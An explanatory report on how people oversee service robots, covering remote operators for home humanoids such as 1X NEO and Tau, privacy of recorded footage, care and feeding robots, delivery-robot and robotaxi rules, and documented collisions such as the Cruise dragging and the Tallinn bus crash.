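There is little independent evidence of what NEO can do between sessions. It completed no tasks by itself when The Wall Street Journal tested it for a day in October 2025, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even with a person controlling every movement in an early press test, NEO took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania. In late September 2026, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described deliveries to US homes as a company plan.

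A person watches each Tau robot for the whole visit. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that each robot has its own trained operator, who works from the company's building and follows the live video while AI handles balance and motor control. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that it is mostly humans who tell the robot where to vacuum. This is closer to teleoperation than to supervised autonomy, although some news reports describe the operators as supervisors who step in when the robot gets stuck.

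Most of the details below come from the companies themselves.

| | 1X NEO | Tau Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| When a person is connected | During sessions that the owner schedules | Throughout the visit |
| What the operator gets | Video from the head, and sound | Video from the head and both wrists, but no sound |
| Who can end it | The owner, through an app | Anyone present |
| Faces | 1X promises to blur people | Tau records faces without blurring |
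| Rooms | The owner marks no-go areas | No bedrooms or bathrooms unless the customer opts in |
| Use of data for training AI | Optional, according to 1X | A condition of the service |

The companies also rely on different safeguards against injury. 1X builds most of its protection into its robot, NEO, which has a padded body, covered joints that can't pinch and motors that pull on tendons. 1X also bars NEO from picking up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, so it could not carry hot tea to a resident.

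These measures are sensible because no operator could react in time to a badly aimed arm. NEO's hand would cover half a metre in about 0.06 seconds at its stated top speed of eight metres a second. 1X reports a score below 250 for the robot on the head injury criterion, a crash-test measure of how violently an impact accelerates the head. US car-safety rules allow up to 390 for a dummy the size of a one-year-old, so NEO's score is reassuring if it holds for the blows and falls that happen in a home, but 1X doesn't give the test conditions. NEO weighs only 30 kilograms, but like any humanoid it could still hurt someone by falling on them.

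Tau depends more on its operators. Koch told CBS News that they keep people and robots apart, and that an operator can trigger a "safety mode" that makes a robot lie down on the floor. Lying down is better than cutting the power and letting the robot fall, but it needs time, clear floor space and a robot that still works properly. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, warned in the same report that a fallen humanoid may thrash as it tries to get up. He would keep one well away from a baby or a child.

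### When will the operators leave?

Both companies want to remove the operators eventually. Koch estimates that Tau will phase them out around 2028 or 2029. PYMNTS reported that Tau had no stated plan to do so, but Koch's estimate is better evidence of the company's intentions. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first, according to SlashGear.

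Those dates look optimistic. Figure, a rival company, reported in September 2026 that its latest humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A similar model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. That is fast progress, but someone still needs to finish the chores the robots fail to complete. Goldberg thinks useful home cleaning is about ten years away.

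Companies may cut operators to save money before the robots are ready to work without them. Tau hopes to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. At one operator-hour each, that would take 25 people working 40 hours a week, not counting breaks or the staff who bring the robots. The $30 for each visit has to cover all of this. Tau would therefore have a strong reason to assign each operator two or three robots at once, and the operator would then be watching a different robot for much of each visit. Another San Francisco company, Gatsby, says its $150 cleaning service already runs without a live operator.

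In China, the household platform 58.com and the robot maker X Square instead send a cleaner into the home with a wheeled robot, at 149 yuan (about $22) for three hours, according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026). Lin Meiqiong, one of the cleaners, said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit". She can pull a child out of the robot's way, but she also has to wipe windows, which can take her attention off the robot. The service is not private even with a cleaner present, because companies use it largely to collect data.

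### What the operator's view costs

Privacy in the home depends on who can see the live video and what happens to the recording. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that Tau limits live video to an operator station in its own building, but that supervisors, engineers and outside contractors may have access to recordings. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that the customer gives Tau a perpetual licence to use the footage. Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, and cannot remove it from models already trained on it. The company says it never sells the data or uses facial recognition on it.

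1X's position on training data is less clear. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that 1X tells customers in its published answers that they can opt out of helping to improve NEO. But according to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich has said that 1X will ask early buyers to agree to let operators look into their homes to collect training data. Both can be true if buyers are free to refuse. Opting out of training does not stop the expert from seeing the kitchen during a session.

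Some privacy measures make the operator less useful. Tau has disabled its robots' microphones, so the operator can't overhear a family argument but also can't hear someone shout "stop". Blurring people hides their faces from the NEO expert, along with any sign that an elderly man is frightened or in pain, but leaves the letters on his table visible. A robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it or find someone who has fallen there.

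A better compromise might be to have the robot detect people on its own at all times and connect a human operator only when the robot signals for help or the resident asks. The operator would then see minutes of home life instead of hours. But nobody would be watching when the robot failed to detect a danger, which is when a human observer would help most. That risk seems acceptable for a padded robot folding towels, but not for a heavy humanoid in a home with a toddler. In that home, a family that refuses continuous video should probably refuse the robot as well.

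Visitors have less say than the owner, because a grandchild, a neighbour or a paid carer may appear on camera without having agreed to anything. A US litigator raises this problem in an article on the legal site Mondaq. He also points to federal rules that require a parent's consent before companies collect data from children under 13. Those rules mainly cover online services aimed at children, or companies that know they are dealing with a child, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a cleaning robot. But if an operator sees a six-year-old on the screen, it is harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

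Visitors may not realise that someone is watching. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* notes that people near a robot may not know whether they are dealing with a remote operator or the robot's own AI. NEO's blue rings help only those who know what blue means. A spoken announcement at the start of each session, and whenever someone new arrives, would take almost no effort.

Recordings can also spread beyond the company that made them. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers in Venezuela had shared images from inside people's homes online, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken the images, and the workers were labeling them for AI training. iRobot said that the people in those homes had agreed to data collection, but they are very unlikely to have expected the images to be posted online.

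Intruders are another risk, since anyone who breaks into an operator's link may get the operator's view and controls. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. PYMNTS reports that Tau builds on hardware from the Chinese company Unitree, and that US regulators barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids the week Tau launched, citing security flaws. Robots already in the country may stay in use. A hijacked humanoid could do much more harm than a hijacked vacuum cleaner, so humanoids need a physical stop that works without the network.

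### The resident as overseer

Tau requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, while 1X advertises that owners can set a list of chores, go out and return to a cleaner home. An empty house is a fairly safe place for a robot to make mistakes. But if the owner leaves an elderly father at home, the father becomes the robot's overseer without having been asked.

A resident may be asleep when a robot needs to be stopped. In 2015, a woman in Changwon, South Korea, was napping on her floor when a robot vacuum cleaner caught her hair, and she had to call emergency services to free her. She was healthy and had a phone within reach, but a frail person trapped under a heavier robot might not be able to reach one.

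A user who is awake may still be unable to reach the stop button. Voice control helps if the robot can understand him after a stroke or over a loud television. A wireless button on his wrist would be better, and it is easy to test. He is a safeguard only if he can stop the robot from his bed, the toilet and the floor, where he may need to, and a relative can check this by asking him to try it in each place.

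Young children, by contrast, can easily reach a robot but have little idea what it might do, and they may treat its hand as a toy. Goldberg warns that some humanoids can pinch a person who tries to pick them up. An adult therefore has to supervise the child as well as the robot.

Judging the robot is harder for someone with dementia. In the family healthcare robot study, most online viewers chose the robot's time for taking medicine over the user's own memory. Those viewers presumably had no reason to doubt their own minds. Someone with memory loss has learned to rely on other people's reminders and could find it even harder to tell a robot that it is wrong. The Alzheimer's Society estimates that about 70% of people in UK care homes have dementia or severe memory problems. A care home should not count these residents as overseers, but it should make sure the robot stops when any of them protests,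 even if the reason makes no sense to staff.

Remote control by relatives could help, but it can conflict with the privacy of the person receiving care. 1X says that owners can monitor its NEO robot, talk through it and control it from anywhere in the world. A daughter could see that her father's robot is about to offer him someone else's pills, but she could also watch him all day. If she owns the robot, the app requires only her consent, although he is the one on camera. He should be able to end a session himself, and the family should agree beforehand what happens if he later loses the ability to decide.

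### Does a care robot save staff any work?

In a care home, the residents most likely to come to harm are often those least able to intervene, so staff must do most of the oversight. Whether the robot still saves them time depends on how much watching it needs. Suppose a worker can take a cup of tea to a resident in three minutes and the robot needs five. If she has to watch the whole trip, she spends two extra minutes on each cup. If she spends one minute loading the robot, and one trip in ten needs a five-minute rescue, she spends an average of 1.5 minutes per cup, half the time it would take her to deliver it herself. A rule requiring her to watch every trip would protect residents, but it would do so by removing the reason to use the robot.

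Studies in real facilities have found that robots can save staff work or add to it. The anthropologist James Wright observed three robots at a Japanese nursing home in 2016 and 2017, and described their use in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Staff stopped using Hug, a machine for lifting residents, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it, repeat its instructions and copy its movements so that residents would follow. Staff had to watch Paro, a robotic seal meant to comfort people, because one resident kept trying to remove its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it.

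The trial shows how oversight can take up the time a robot is supposed to save, though it covered only one home and older machines. Hug's problem was also mostly the need to move it from room to room. A lift fixed to the ceiling of each room might have done better with the same supervision.

Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka looked at many more homes in a 2021 study of Japanese survey data. Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the economists used regional differences in subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. This doesn't fit the idea that robots replace carers. It could mean that robots make the job easier, create extra work, or both. The survey did not measure how much time staff spent watching the robots.

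A busy ward may need a robot's help but have little time to supervise it. In 2008, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi described a delivery robot at an American hospital that staff accepted on the maternity ward but resented on the busier medical wards. There, the robot got in the way and needed attention from people who were caring for much sicker patients.

Most research on care robots focuses on questions other than oversight. Market Business News cites a 2025 review of 41 studies with older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life alongside concerns about usability and safety. A manager deciding how many people to put on the night shift also needs to know how often the robot called for help, how long each call took and what the staff had to leave undone.

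### A feeding robot that decides when to ask

Sometimes the person receiving care is the best overseer. About a million people in the United States cannot eat without help. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a robot arm that picks up food with a fork and asks the diner for advice when it is unsure how. Foods vary too much for any robot to practise on all of them. For example, a carrot needs a firm stab straight down, while a slice of banana slides off unless the fork goes in at an angle.

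The robot looks at a picture of the food and chooses among six ways of picking it up, or asks. It treats this as a "contextual bandit" problem, in which a learner makes repeated choices and sees only the result of the option it took. For each method, it estimates the chance of success and a margin of uncertainty around the estimate, then works out how badly its favourite might compare with the runner-up:

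gap = (second-best estimate + margin) − (best estimate − margin)

The robot asks a question when the gap is larger than the question's predicted burden multiplied by a weight that the designer sets. Suppose the robot rates a vertical stab at 0.7 and an angled one at 0.6, each with a margin of 0.2. The gap is the top of the angled stab's range minus the bottom of the vertical stab's range, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the weighted burden is 0.2, the robot asks. If it has just asked several questions and the weighted burden has risen to 0.4, it tries the vertical stab instead. Once experience has cut both margins to 0.05, the gap is zero and the robot has no reason to ask.

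Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study to predict how much a robot's questions burden the people who answer them. The participants were 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them and three occupational therapists who simulated having them. They answered a question every minute or two, sometimes while adding numbers or transcribing a video, and rated how demanding each one was. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required participants to draw a box round the food or explain why an attempt had failed. The average workload score was 0.36 for people without limitations and 0.40 for the other participants, a small but statistically significant difference.

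In simulation, that difference had a surprisingly large effect. The table shows the average success per attempt when the designers gave success more weight than workload.

| Whose ratings the robot learned from | Never asks | Asks selectively | Always asks | Foods the selective robot asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without limitations | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Both groups | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 67% |
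| People with limitations, and therapists | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 33% |

A robot that learned only from the people it was meant to help asked questions so rarely that it did little better than one that never asked. Banerjee and colleagues present this as an appropriate response to these people's greater workload. It could also be worse for someone who would gladly answer a question to get the banana. On the combined score for success and workload, the selective robot did not clearly beat the one that always asked in any of the three cases. All of these figures are rough because there were only three runs per setting.

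The test with a real robot arm went better. Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, answered the robot's questions by voice as it picked up banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The selective robot succeeded 26% more often than the fully autonomous one, mainly because it asked about the banana. It also raised the workload score 47% less than a robot that always asked. The participant with multiple sclerosis, aged 46, found all three versions easy, perhaps because asking for and directing help was already part of daily life. The other 18 were aged 19 to 31 and had no mobility limitations, so the trial provides little evidence of how tiring the questions would be for typical users over a month of meals.

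The diner can see the plate well and knows what they want to eat, so no stranger needs to watch. But the system decides when to ask the diner based on how uncertain it is about picking up food, where a mistake usually means a dropped piece of banana. This measure of uncertainty does not cover bringing the fork to the mouth, which could injure someone if it goes wrong.

Other groups and some of the same researchers have since tested whole meals. In 2025, Amal Nanavati and colleagues reported on a feeding robot that people with motor impairments used in places such as a cafeteria and an office. One user, who had helped design the robot, also used it at home for five days. Problems arose that the designers had not foreseen, and people finished their meals largely because they could take over parts of the task. The FEAST system, also from 2025, added drinking and mouth-wiping, and let users give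 instructions by head movement, button or web page. Two people with mobility limitations each ate three meals with it at home, but both had worked on the project. Neither study was designed to repeat Banerjee's comparison of asking with not asking.

### Carrying a tray, feeding and lifting

These three tasks need different overseers, because they differ in how much time there is and in what happens when the robot stops.

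| Task | Time available | Who can intervene | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a tray | About a second before a collision; a little longer after a spill | Someone standing nearby; a frail resident hardly at all | Usually, on wheels, though the drink may spill |
| Feeding | A second or two as the fork approaches; a few minutes if the person chokes | The diner, if able to turn away or signal; a carer at the table | Usually, if the fork is outside the mouth |
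| Lifting a person | Perhaps minutes if a strap starts to slip; under half a second in a fall | Staff who know the manual release | Only when a bed, chair or floor supports the person |

For the tray, serving cooler tea may help more than adding an overseer, and a lid helps too. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that most adults get third-degree burns from water in two seconds at 66°C, about six seconds at 60°C and about thirty seconds at 54°C. Older people's skin burns faster, and milder burns come sooner, so these times are not safe limits. Cooler tea could give a care worker across the room time to pull wet clothing away, but with very hot tea she would almost certainly arrive too late.

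When a robot feeds someone, the diner can often intervene faster than anyone else by closing their mouth or turning their head. But some people can't lean forward, so the robot has to put the food inside their mouth. Freezing is then unsafe because a spasm could drive the person onto the fork. Rajat Kumar Jenamani and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a robot that responds differently to a bite, a push of the tongue and a sudden spasm, which they tested with 13 people who had mobility limitations. The robot has to make these responses itself, but it can't perform first aid, so someone at risk of choking still needs a person close by even if the robot never makes a mistake.

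A resident being lifted has almost no control. Someone who slips from a sling 80 centimetres above the floor lands 0.4 seconds later, before a carer could move. The useful checks therefore come before the lift, when carers have time to look at the straps, the battery and the resident's position. The US Food and Drug Administration says that most ordinary patient lifts need two or more carers. One can watch the resident's face while the other keeps a hand on the controls. A robotic lift should have as many carers until trials show that fewer are enough. Robear, a well-known Japanese robot built to lift people in its arms, never went on sale, so most practical experience comes from much simpler machines.

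### Injuries, near misses and missing records

The documented cases involving home robots are few and mostly minor, such as the caught hair in Changwon and NEO's stumble at the dishwasher. SlashGear also mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. These cases don't show a pattern. They became known because someone called an ambulance or happened to be filming. If a robot knocks over an old woman in her kitchen at night, the only evidence may be a bruise that she can't explain.

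Surgical robots have a longer record, because US manufacturers must report serious incidents with medical devices. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues found reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and more than 8,000 malfunctions involving these robots between 2000 and 2013. The reports do not prove that the robots caused the harm, and many incidents probably went unreported. But researchers could use them to see which faults recurred, including burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients. A humanoid that folds laundry is not a medical device, so this reporting requirement does not cover it.

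No public register of service robots in homes and care facilities records how many hours they worked. Without the hours, nobody can calculate injury rates or compare them between robots with and without remote operators. Data on near misses are even scarcer, although Tau must have some that are useful, since it records every visit and notes what went wrong. If Tau announced that operators had put robots into safety mode ten times in a month, that could mean ten near misses or ten false alarms. To interpret the figure, an outsider would need the number of visits, the video of each stop and some idea of what the robot would have done next.

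## What can oversight do on streets and in other public places?

In public places, remote overseers are most useful to robots that have stopped and are waiting for advice. Collisions usually happen too fast for them to prevent. The rules for delivery robots and robotaxis (driverless taxis) mostly require someone to be available, without requiring anyone to watch constantly. Robotaxis are the best comparison for service robots, despite being much faster, because their makers have disclosed more about their remote staff and crashes.

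### People who never agreed to take part

Unlike care-home residents, who can get to know the tea robot, pedestrians meet delivery robots without warning. They can't tell whether a robot has detected them and usually have no way to stop it. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that councillors in Glendale, California, at first didn't know which company had put robots on their pavements. One councillor saw a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person.

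Bystanders sometimes intervene. In October 2025, an Avride delivery robot collided with a 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City. He says it suddenly cut in front of him and that he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026). When the robot tried to continue its delivery, people nearby reportedly blocked it with their legs. The cyclist plans to sue. Avride says it programs its robots to follow traffic and safety rules.

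Blocking a robot can also lead to arrest. Police in Philadelphia handcuffed a 78-year-old retired teacher who stood in front of an Avride robot and refused to move, according to Mediafax's *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot*. She was protesting over delivery workers' jobs, and nobody was in danger. Still, a passer-by who has heard of her case might hesitate before stepping in front of a robot that is about to hurt someone.

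### What the rules require

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed small remotely operated vehicles on pavements at up to six kilometres an hour. Each vehicle must have an emergency stop button that bystanders can easily reach from the front or back. The business must notify the local public safety commission in advance, and the remote operator must work the controls reliably and avoid endangering anyone. The law does not set a reaction time or limit how many vehicles one person may operate.

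US states generally require less. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* lets a business run a delivery robot if a human agent "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. The Louisiana Legislature's *§210.2. Operator of personal delivery device* also requires the agent to be trained. Because both laws use "or", someone who could watch the video but not stop the robot might satisfy them. The Iowa Legislature's *Chapter 321O* requires the ability to both monitor the robot and control it remotely while it is in use. Iowa also treats injury claims as if a pedestrian had caused the harm.

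The Texas Legislature defines these robots as machines that can operate with "the remote support and supervision of a human". That wording suggests the person must do more than be available, but the Legislature doesn't specify how much attention is needed. Missouri's definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers robots that navigate "with or without" a person's active control or monitoring.

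Cities can be much stricter. San Francisco's testing permits, created in 2017, require a human operator within 30 feet (about nine metres) of the robot. That person might be able to pull the robot away from someone, but a company that has to pay one attendant per robot gains little from using robots for deliveries. Toronto has banned delivery robots from pavements since 2021. Chicago's pilot programme runs until May 2027, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions*, although the city has banned the robots from two small areas.

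California's rules for driverless cars and trucks set response times. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these standards from test vehicles to those in commercial service.

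| Rule | Must someone watch constantly? | Must someone be available? | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona and Louisiana, delivery robots | No | Yes, able to monitor or control | None |
| Iowa, delivery robots | No | Yes, able to monitor and control | None |
| Texas, delivery robots | Unclear; the definition mentions "supervision" | Yes, remotely | None |
| Missouri, delivery robots | No | Not under the definition | None |
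| San Francisco, testing permits | Not in so many words | Yes, within 30 feet | None |
| Japan, small remotely operated vehicles | Not in so many words | Yes, a remote operator | None |
| California, driverless vehicles | Not in the rules as announced | Yes, for first responders | 30 seconds for calls; two minutes to direct vehicles out of an emergency zone |

The California deadlines help when a robotaxi blocks a firefighter's route, but they are far too long to prevent a robotaxi from hitting a pedestrian.

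### Advising a vehicle and driving it

Remote driving is teleoperation on a road. In remote assistance, a person only gives information or advice, and the vehicle's software decides whether and how to act on it.

Seven American companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. The published collection begins with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a maker of self-driving trucks. In an example from Motional's letter, a robotaxi reaches a blocked pick-up area, stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past the obstruction. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays put if something is in the way.

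This arrangement makes latency less dangerous, because the car doesn't need a person to brake for it. If the connection drops, the car can stop or pull over by itself. A delivery robot waiting at a kerb could get advice in the same way.

Tesla also lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over when the car is stopped or almost stopped, and drive it at up to ten miles an hour. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

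All seven companies say that their software would reject unsafe advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) casts doubt on this by citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors. But when it requests help because it is unsure of a fact, it can't easily check the agent's answer, so that answer may effectively determine what the car does.

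Delivery companies have moved in the same direction. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* says that Coco, one of the larger firms, used to have people drive its robots for the whole trip, but nearly all companies now use autonomous robots, with supervisors stepping in only when necessary. In March 2026, a Coco robot and one from its rival Serve each hit a bus shelter in Chicago. IBTimes Singapore describes Coco's robots as remotely piloted, so it is unclear whether a person was steering its robot in the Chicago crash.

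### How many people help the robotaxis?

Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. In 2023 its former rival Cruise reported one for every 15 to 20. Waymo's agents answer requests from any car that needs help rather than watching particular cars. They usually reply within seconds, and the car often resolves the problem before they do.

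All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in, but Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit for its own cars. They drive about four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If each request takes 30 seconds and agents never pause, they can answer at most one request every 2.8 miles. The real rate is probably much lower, since agents take breaks and Waymo needs spare capacity for busy periods.

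The letters and the Senate report give these details:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
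| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

The Senate report treats Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines as a safety risk, partly because of the longer communication delay. An extra tenth of a second would matter in remote driving, but it makes little difference to a stopped car that waits several seconds for advice. The report's argument that those agents need not hold a US driver's licence seems stronger, since they may have to interpret American road signs and school bus signals.

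Many robots can also need help at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said the spike in requests delayed its answers and added to the congestion. The tea robots in the earlier queue calculation had the same problem when their network dropped.

### A red light in Tallinn

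At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and several standing passengers fell. The bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Up to nine people were hurt, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said bright advertising boards and traffic lights had confused the robot's sensors, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.

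Once the robot had left the kerb, a remote operator could have done very little. Under the earlier assumptions, a robot moving at walking pace travels about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane, before an attentive operator stops it. The robot might therefore have stopped in front of the bus, and a driver who sees an object in the road will brake whether or not it is moving.

The best chance to intervene was before the robot crossed. If it had waited at the kerb and sent a picture of the signal, a person would have had time to say that it was red. If each check took 20 seconds, one operator could check 180 crossings an hour, though they might come to trust the robots and check less carefully, a problem known as automation complacency.

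Starship doesn't watch its robots continuously. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Aaviksoo says that continuously watching several thousand robots is not physically possible or "economically sustainable". Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026) reports him as saying that Starship's robots had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times. As with the tea robot's 200 safe deliveries, even 4,000 crossings without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 1,300.

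Accounts also differ on what happened next. The city's transport company said the robot fled, while Aaviksoo said it contacted the office team, which moved it to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. Estonian rules require the operator to call the emergency services if someone is hurt and the operator can recognise this, for instance through a camera. The injured people were inside the bus, probably out of view of the robot's cameras.

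### Two robotaxi collisions

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching about seven miles an hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Their report, published in January 2024, says the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

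The car contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre, but the centre could hardly have helped. The dragging lasted about four seconds, if the car sped up and slowed down evenly. Someone who needed three seconds to notice the problem and get a stop command to the car would have spared the woman only the last part of it, and remote assistants normally can't brake the car. A driver on board would have heard or felt the impact before the car moved off again, and so could have prevented injuries that a remote overseer probably could not.

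The aftermath also shows that review after the event is weak when nobody makes sure that regulators see the important part of a recording. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

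In a January 2026 collision closer to the running-child example, a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo car, suffering minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under six, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Federal regulators opened an investigation. Under hard braking, the drop in speed that Waymo reported takes about 0.6 seconds. An operator with a total delay of 1.8 seconds probably wouldn't have started braking before the impact, so automatic braking was the only realistic protection.

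### When a robot blocks the way

A stationary robot can be dangerous to someone who can't walk around it. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp. The lights were about to change, and she had to force her way onto the pavement. The University of Pittsburgh paused the company's robot trial there.

In September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and uses a mobility scooter, posted a video of a similar problem in West Hollywood. A Serve robot kept moving into his path and stopping, and the two collided.

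An overseer might have had time to help in both cases, because the problem lasted several seconds and the robot only needed to move aside. But the robot would have had to send a request for help, and a robot waiting at a kerb may appear to be working correctly. A rule against waiting on ramps would have helped Ackerman more reliably than a remote operator. For cases like Chaney's, the robot could alert someone whenever it and a person both keep stopping and starting.

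Bystanders with limited mobility may also be least able to defend themselves. Wilkins reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. No court has established what happened. If her account is right, a remote operator might have reacted too late to prevent the first impact but could have prevented some of the later ones. A stop button could also have helped her, if she could reach it from the ground.

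Complaints are a poor measure of how common these problems are. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots and receives few complaints, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* The robots may cause little trouble there, but people also can't easily complain if they don't know who runs a robot, and someone who avoids a street because of the robots may never tell the city.

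### Security robots, cleaners and humanoids in crowds

Security robots can make people wrongly believe that someone is watching. In 2019, a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on a police-branded patrol robot to report a fight. The robot told her to step out of the way. The button was not yet connected to the police department, and calls went to the robot's maker, Knightscope. Anyone who relies on such a button may lose time they could have used to phone for help.

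An overseer may also struggle to protect children from a patrol robot. In 2016, a Knightscope robot weighing about 136 kilograms knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a California shopping centre and, according to his parents, ran over his foot. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run backwards into it. On either account, a remote guard would have had to predict where the toddler would move next. A robot that stopped whenever a small child came close would have been safer than one that tried to steer around the child.

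Shops and stations can take a simpler precaution with robot floor scrubbers by running them after the public has gone home. If a robot has to work during opening hours, an attendant can put up barriers and deal with wet floors, which a remote operator cannot do.

Organisers of events with humanoids can also keep spectators at a distance. At a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, a humanoid lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. The organisers called it a simple robot failure. The staff could act quickly because they were beside the robot, and the barrier gave the spectators some protection before anyone reacted. Attendants need protection too, because they have to get close to a malfunctioning robot. At a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing two months later, one robot ran into a barrier and knocked over its operator.

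### What crash figures can show

The most direct evidence on human safeguards in vehicles comes from test drivers. In 2020, Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles that the company's cars had driven automatically with a trained operator at the wheel. When an operator took over, the researchers could simulate what the car would have done otherwise. They counted 29 collisions or contacts that happened only in simulation and 18 real ones, including any in another 65,000 driverless miles.

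The operators therefore seem to have prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles. This result supports having an attentive person on board while a system is still being tested, though it depends on Waymo's own simulations and on cars from 2019. The operators were also trained and sat at the controls, unlike a remote assistant or a shopkeeper with a delivery robot outside. Even an operator at the wheel can fail, as happened in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

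More recent figures suggest that cars can be safe without anyone on board. Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million driverless miles. Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on how well the human figures match the roads and times of day that its cars drive. The effect of human oversight also can't be isolated, because remote assistance was available throughout.

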